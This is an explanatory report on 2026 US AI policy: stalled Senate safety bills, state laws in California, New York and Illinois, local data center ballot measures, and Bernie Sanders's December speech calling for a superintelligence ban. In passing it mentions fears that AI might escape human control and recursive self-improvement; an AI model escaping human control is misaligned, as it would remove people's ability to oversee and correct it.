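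In September, senators were negotiating a stricter bill. Their draft included a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and would have let the federal government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would also have overridden state AI laws. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill.

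| Proposal (2026) | Federal demands on developers | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | Address and disclose catastrophic risks; audits twice a year for leading companies | No laws on model development for three years |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Duty of care; government can block unsafe models | Overridden |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September | Pause until rules exist, then approval before deployment; no superintelligence | Not mentioned in the summary |

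The Senate draft resembled Sanders's ideas more than the arguments about him would suggest. His March proposal made federal approval of AI products a condition for resuming data center construction. Six months later, Senate negotiators were considering letting the federal government block unsafe models, though this power would probably be narrower than the one Sanders proposed. Sanders may have influenced them, but the summer's security incidents are at least as likely a cause.

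Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month and that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bill before the election. Preemption is hard to compromise on because supporters of a single national standard want state rules removed in return for accepting federal ones, while supporters of strict rules don't want to give up working state laws for a federal law that might be weak.

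### After the election

The Democrats won both chambers in November, which changed the discussion of AI but not the law. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He proposed a special Senate committee on AI and outside evaluation of models, and suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves. That ban would be narrower than Sanders's because it would cover one route to superintelligence rather than every system that matches human abilities.

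Van Hollen answered with a plan for mandatory, independent evaluation of leading AI companies, legal liability for developers and a joint congressional committee. He wrote that the American people, "not a small handful of tech leaders", should decide how AI develops (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). His wording is very close to Sanders's, but his policies are nearer than Sanders's to the standards most voters prefer.

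A special committee could also become a way to postpone decisions. Schumer led a major Senate effort on AI in 2023 and conducted much of it behind closed doors. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call this a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. They objected at the time and want the new majority to work in public. Their concern is directly relevant to Sanders's complaint about billionaires, because voters can't tell whose advice senators are following when they meet in private.

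Even a determined majority will have trouble passing a law in 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats will need Republican support, and Trump can veto any bill that Congress passes. Sanders's bills are less likely to pass than a compromise on testing and liability.

### The states

State legislatures acted sooner. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report them, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison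 Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws also affect people in other states, because a company that writes a safety framework for California will usually apply it to the same model everywhere. So Americans had some AI safety rules when Sanders posted in May, although Congress had not made them. The state laws are much milder than his bills. They mostly require companies to describe their precautions and report failures, and none of the three requires government approval before a model is released.

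### Has Congress regulated AI?

Congress had barely regulated AI by May 2026, though it had passed at least one law that covers some uses of the technology. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Older laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety can also apply when a company uses AI.

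But no federal law required AI developers to test their most advanced models or take precautions against catastrophic accidents. Those are the kinds of rules at issue when people tell pollsters that AI safety should be regulated. Sanders told NPR in June that Congress had not passed "one significant piece of legislation" to regulate AI, which was accurate for the development of the technology but too sweeping if he also meant how people use it.

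The same was true in early December. Fortune reported in September that Congress had done little to rein in the industry. The bipartisan talks then stalled, and the plans made after the election were for the next Congress. Sanders could still fairly complain that lawmakers hadn't acted, but by then it was no longer fair to suggest they weren't trying.

Congress's inaction is weaker evidence for Sanders's claim that it listens to billionaires, because its record fits gridlock better. Congress hadn't passed the national rulebook that Leading the Future wants either. In July 2025, all but one of the senators who voted chose to let the states keep regulating AI. A Congress that did what AI investors wanted would probably have blocked the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

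## The votes of November 2026 and Sanders's use of them

On 3 November 2026, dozens of American communities voted on whether to restrict data centers, and nearly all chose to do so. A month later, Sanders cited the results in the Senate while calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. These votes are stronger evidence than a poll because many of them changed what companies may build. But they concerned local construction, a much smaller matter than the one Sanders raised.

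### The ballot measures

CNBC counted 41 local data center measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ohio had 21 of them and Illinois had seven. The table gives examples from *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

| Place | What voters decided |
|---|---|
| Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | To ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts |
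| Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio | To ban data centers outright |
| Seven measures in Illinois | To back a moratorium or restrictions in some places, and to reject advisory questions in favor of data centers in others |
| A community in Nevada | Not to allow data centers in the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area |
| A community in New Jersey | To oppose data centers in an advisory question |
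| A community in Wisconsin | To require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Not to require extra reviews for industrial developments, including data centers |

These decisions vary widely in strength. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, overstates their effect by writing that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned data centers or halted all planned ones. Advisory votes are not binding, and the four Ohio towns with a 25-megawatt limit still allow small data centers. Sanders's March bill has a similar threshold of 20 megawatts.

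The Wisconsin measure gives residents the final say on projects, much like one of the conditions in Sanders's bill. It doesn't stop any project by itself, and it would apply to an expensive factory as much as to a data center.

Harwood was the industry's only win, but its voters weren't asked to approve a data center. Some may have wanted one, while others may just have wanted less paperwork for all businesses. Political Wire quotes a Bloomberg headline saying that one town voted "in favor of data centers", which goes further than the ballot question.

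### 40 of 41, or 46 of 47?

Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted 40 wins for opponents of data centers in 41 contests, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), an article on Sanders's speech, puts the figure at 46 of 47.

The larger total matches a count by the progressive media outlet More Perfect Union. In *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026), the outlet calls all 47 measures "moratoriums", although many of those in the table were not moratoriums. Both totals include 21 measures in Ohio, so the six extra ones were presumably in other states.

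Slade and colleagues write that all but one of the 47 measures passed, but also that eight were still undecided on 10 November. At most 39 can have passed by then, so their count of 46 must include measures that were only ahead. Later in the article, they write that 44 of the 47 passed. Giella's figure may be the final result or a repeat of the early one. "Passed" is also the wrong word for places like the Nevada community, where opponents won by voting no.

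The discrepancy matters little for Sanders's argument, since opponents won at least 94% of the contests by any of these counts.

They also won by wide margins. Of the 265,967 votes that Slade and colleagues counted, 77% were for restricting data centers in some way. (Sanders's May post also includes a 77% figure, but this is a coincidence.) The result is close to what polls had suggested. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 73% of those with a view opposed a local data center.

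### Why people voted for restrictions

Most of the reported reasons were practical. Trapnell lists water and electricity demand, noise from cooling systems and generators, the land data centers occupy, and pressure on local power grids. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs and local control.

Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time he asked people about their problems. Mahoney also reports anger about pollution and describes the campaigns as part of a long fight by Black environmental groups over who has to live beside polluting industries. In Texas, which had none of the 41 measures, some of the anger was about tax breaks. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites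 an estimate that the state's sales tax exemption for data centers will cost it almost $3.3 billion. A community organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed that the state was giving away billions while closing schools.

These accounts come from journalists and organizers, not from a survey of people who voted on the measures, so they can't show how common each reason was. Some people may have voted against AI itself. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told a Newsweek panel that voters felt "the world was spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about one specific thing AI was doing. That sounds more like the worry behind the 70% in Sanders's May post than a complaint about noise.

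### What the measures can't show

The communities that voted were not a random sample of the country. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Mahoney, so they were probably in places where opponents had already organized. In this respect, the communities resemble an unweighted opt-in panel. About half of the measures were also in one state.

The number of voters was also small. The 47 measures drew an average of about 5,700 votes. More than 100 million Americans voted in each of the previous two midterms, so if turnout was similar in 2026, fewer than 3 in 1,000 voters cast a vote on data centers.

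Other evidence suggests that the results didn't depend only on where the votes took place. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, which Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction. An exit poll found that large majorities of midterm voters opposed data centers in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). If every town in the country had voted, opponents would probably have won most of the contests, though perhaps not 40 out of 41.

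One clear advantage of the votes over the 97% in the May post is that they can have economic costs, since a town that bans data centers may lose jobs, investment and property taxes. After the election, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, warned that communities could miss out on tax revenue and payments from tech companies (ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026)).

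But the voters weren't giving up AI, since someone in Granville can vote to ban data centers and keep using a chatbot that runs in another state. A ban on superintelligence would be different, because nobody could get its benefits from somewhere else. None of the measures that Trapnell describes mentioned safety tests, federal approval of AI models or how powerful an AI system may become.

### Did AI decide votes for Congress?

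Some commentators thought the measures reflected a much larger revolt. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) presents hatred of data centers as the main lesson of the Democratic victory. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) argues that data centers played a role in a surprise win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district.

Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" in post-election polling on what drove people's votes. NBC's exit polls found that voters cared most about economic issues (Knox, 2026, in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*).

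The 1% probably understates the effect of data centers. A voter who blamed them for a high electricity bill might well have named the cost of living as the reason for their vote, and candidates often linked the two as well. Buchanan also reported that when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. So many people can favor a crackdown on AI without voting because of it, as earlier surveys had also suggested.

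Candidates treated data centers as an important issue. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned them, ABC News reports, and Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. The total is nearly five times what AI super PACs spent on House and Senate races, but it includes state races, and some of the ads may have mentioned data centers only in passing. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent pressured him, then supported one and won the race for governor.

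It is harder to show that these positions won elections. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published were "AI boosters" on its scorecard of lawmakers' records. But the magazine rated Republicans in Congress as generally much friendlier to data centers than Democrats, so in a bad year for Republicans, many boosters would have lost even if nobody had cared about AI. A fairer test would compare Republican boosters with Republican skeptics in similarly close districts.

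The magazine's Senate figure is even weaker. The magazine counted three of the five defeated Republican senators (60%) as boosters, but only two had booster scores. It added the third, Darline Graham of South Carolina, because AI money supported her.

More Perfect Union counted at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had campaigned for a federal data center moratorium, 17 of whom took a seat from Republicans. This count can't show whether the promise helped without the number of losing candidates who also made it. In races for governor, the research project Data Center Watch found that 32 of 34 winners supported stronger regulation and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. With so many winners in favor of restrictions, positions on data centers can't have separated winners from losers very well.

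The 47 may be the more useful number for Sanders. They make up only about 9% of Congress, but his March bill had attracted few cosponsors, and these members have told voters that they want something like it.

### The "national emergency" speech

According to Mullick's *Bernie Sanders calls AI a national emergency, seeks development ban* (2026), Sanders spoke on the Senate floor on Wednesday, 2 December. (Giella dates the speech to Tuesday, 1 December, but Fortune and Axios also report Wednesday.) Sanders called AI a "national emergency" that required immediate action from Congress.

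He drew almost the same conclusion from the ballot measures as he had from the polls in May. He called the results "an unmistakable message" and said that "Congress must start listening to the American people" and stand up to the campaign money and lobbying of "the Big Tech oligarchs". A month earlier, Fox Business had used the phrase "unmistakable message" in its headline on the measures.

The rest of his evidence had changed since May, when he cited polls. In December he relied heavily on people who know the technology. In *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, Curi (2026), who saw the speech in advance, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, several executives and more than 1,000 scientists. Giella reports that Sanders said he was "not an expert" but that it was time for Congress to start listening to experts.

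This is better evidence for his new request, because voters' preferences can't establish whether a machine might escape human control. Still, experts who warn of a danger don't necessarily support a permanent ban, and the statement Hinton signed didn't call for one.

Sanders also cited the technology outages of November, which disrupted banks, air travel and email. He said they might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns" in hospitals, the water supply and other essential services. This was the weakest part of his case, because the Trump administration said the outages weren't major coordinated cyberattacks, and a network can fail for many reasons unrelated to AI.

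His demands had also grown, from regulation in May to the pause and ban in his September bill. He expected people to call him an alarmist and answered that he "would rather be safe than sorry".

He compared AI to a toy that injures children and a restaurant that makes its customers ill, and pointed out that the authorities would investigate the toymaker and close the restaurant. Both comparisons are good arguments for regulation but weaker arguments for a permanent ban, because a state that closes one dirty restaurant lets the others stay open and inspects them.

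### Do the votes support a ban?

The ballot results support some of Sanders's other ideas much better than they support a ban on superintelligence. They are strong evidence that people want a say in whether a data center opens near them, and reasonable evidence that voters in some states want at least a temporary halt. The national moratorium he proposed in March therefore fits these results best, although it would also apply to communities that want the jobs and taxes.

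Treating the votes as evidence of opposition to superintelligence also assumes that people voted against data centers because they fear what AI might become. A few probably did, since safety standards for the AI inside local data centers reduced opposition to the centers in the AI Policy Institute's survey. But that result suggests these opponents would accept regulated AI, not that they want to stop the technology.

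Sanders could have cited evidence that was closer to the subject, from polls that asked about advanced AI. About two in three Americans told Politico that there was at least a "moderate" risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, according to Giella, and 68% of likely voters favored the September bill in the Data for Progress poll. Neither result shows that people prefer a ban to strict safety rules.

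### Responses to the speech

Much of the early coverage was about the word "emergency". Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, pointed out that only the president can formally declare one, and compared the speech to shouting in a crowded office that you are bankrupt. The objection is correct but a little literal, since Sanders said AI was an emergency "in my view" and asked Congress to act. But his office invited the criticism by announcing that he was declaring a national emergency. No vote followed the speech, and the superintelligence bill hadn't moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September.

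Mullick contrasted the speech with the technology industry's argument that the country must keep developing AI to stay competitive and innovative. Curi treated the speech as groundwork for the 2028 presidential election, in which the survival of humanity could become a campaign issue. She also reported that a pause and a ban were gaining support among rising progressives such as Abdul El-Sayed, the newly elected senator from Michigan.

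Gioino saw the speech mainly as a preview of 2027. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, where Democrats will decide which bills get votes and which executives have to testify. He is also due to chair the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee again. As chair, he can hold hearings on AI and jobs, but he won't control whether the new bill advances if it goes to the Commerce Committee, as the old one did.

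In December 2010, Sanders spoke in the Senate for more than eight and a half hours against extending tax cuts for the wealthy. The speech made him a national figure, but it did not stop the tax deal, which became law a week later.
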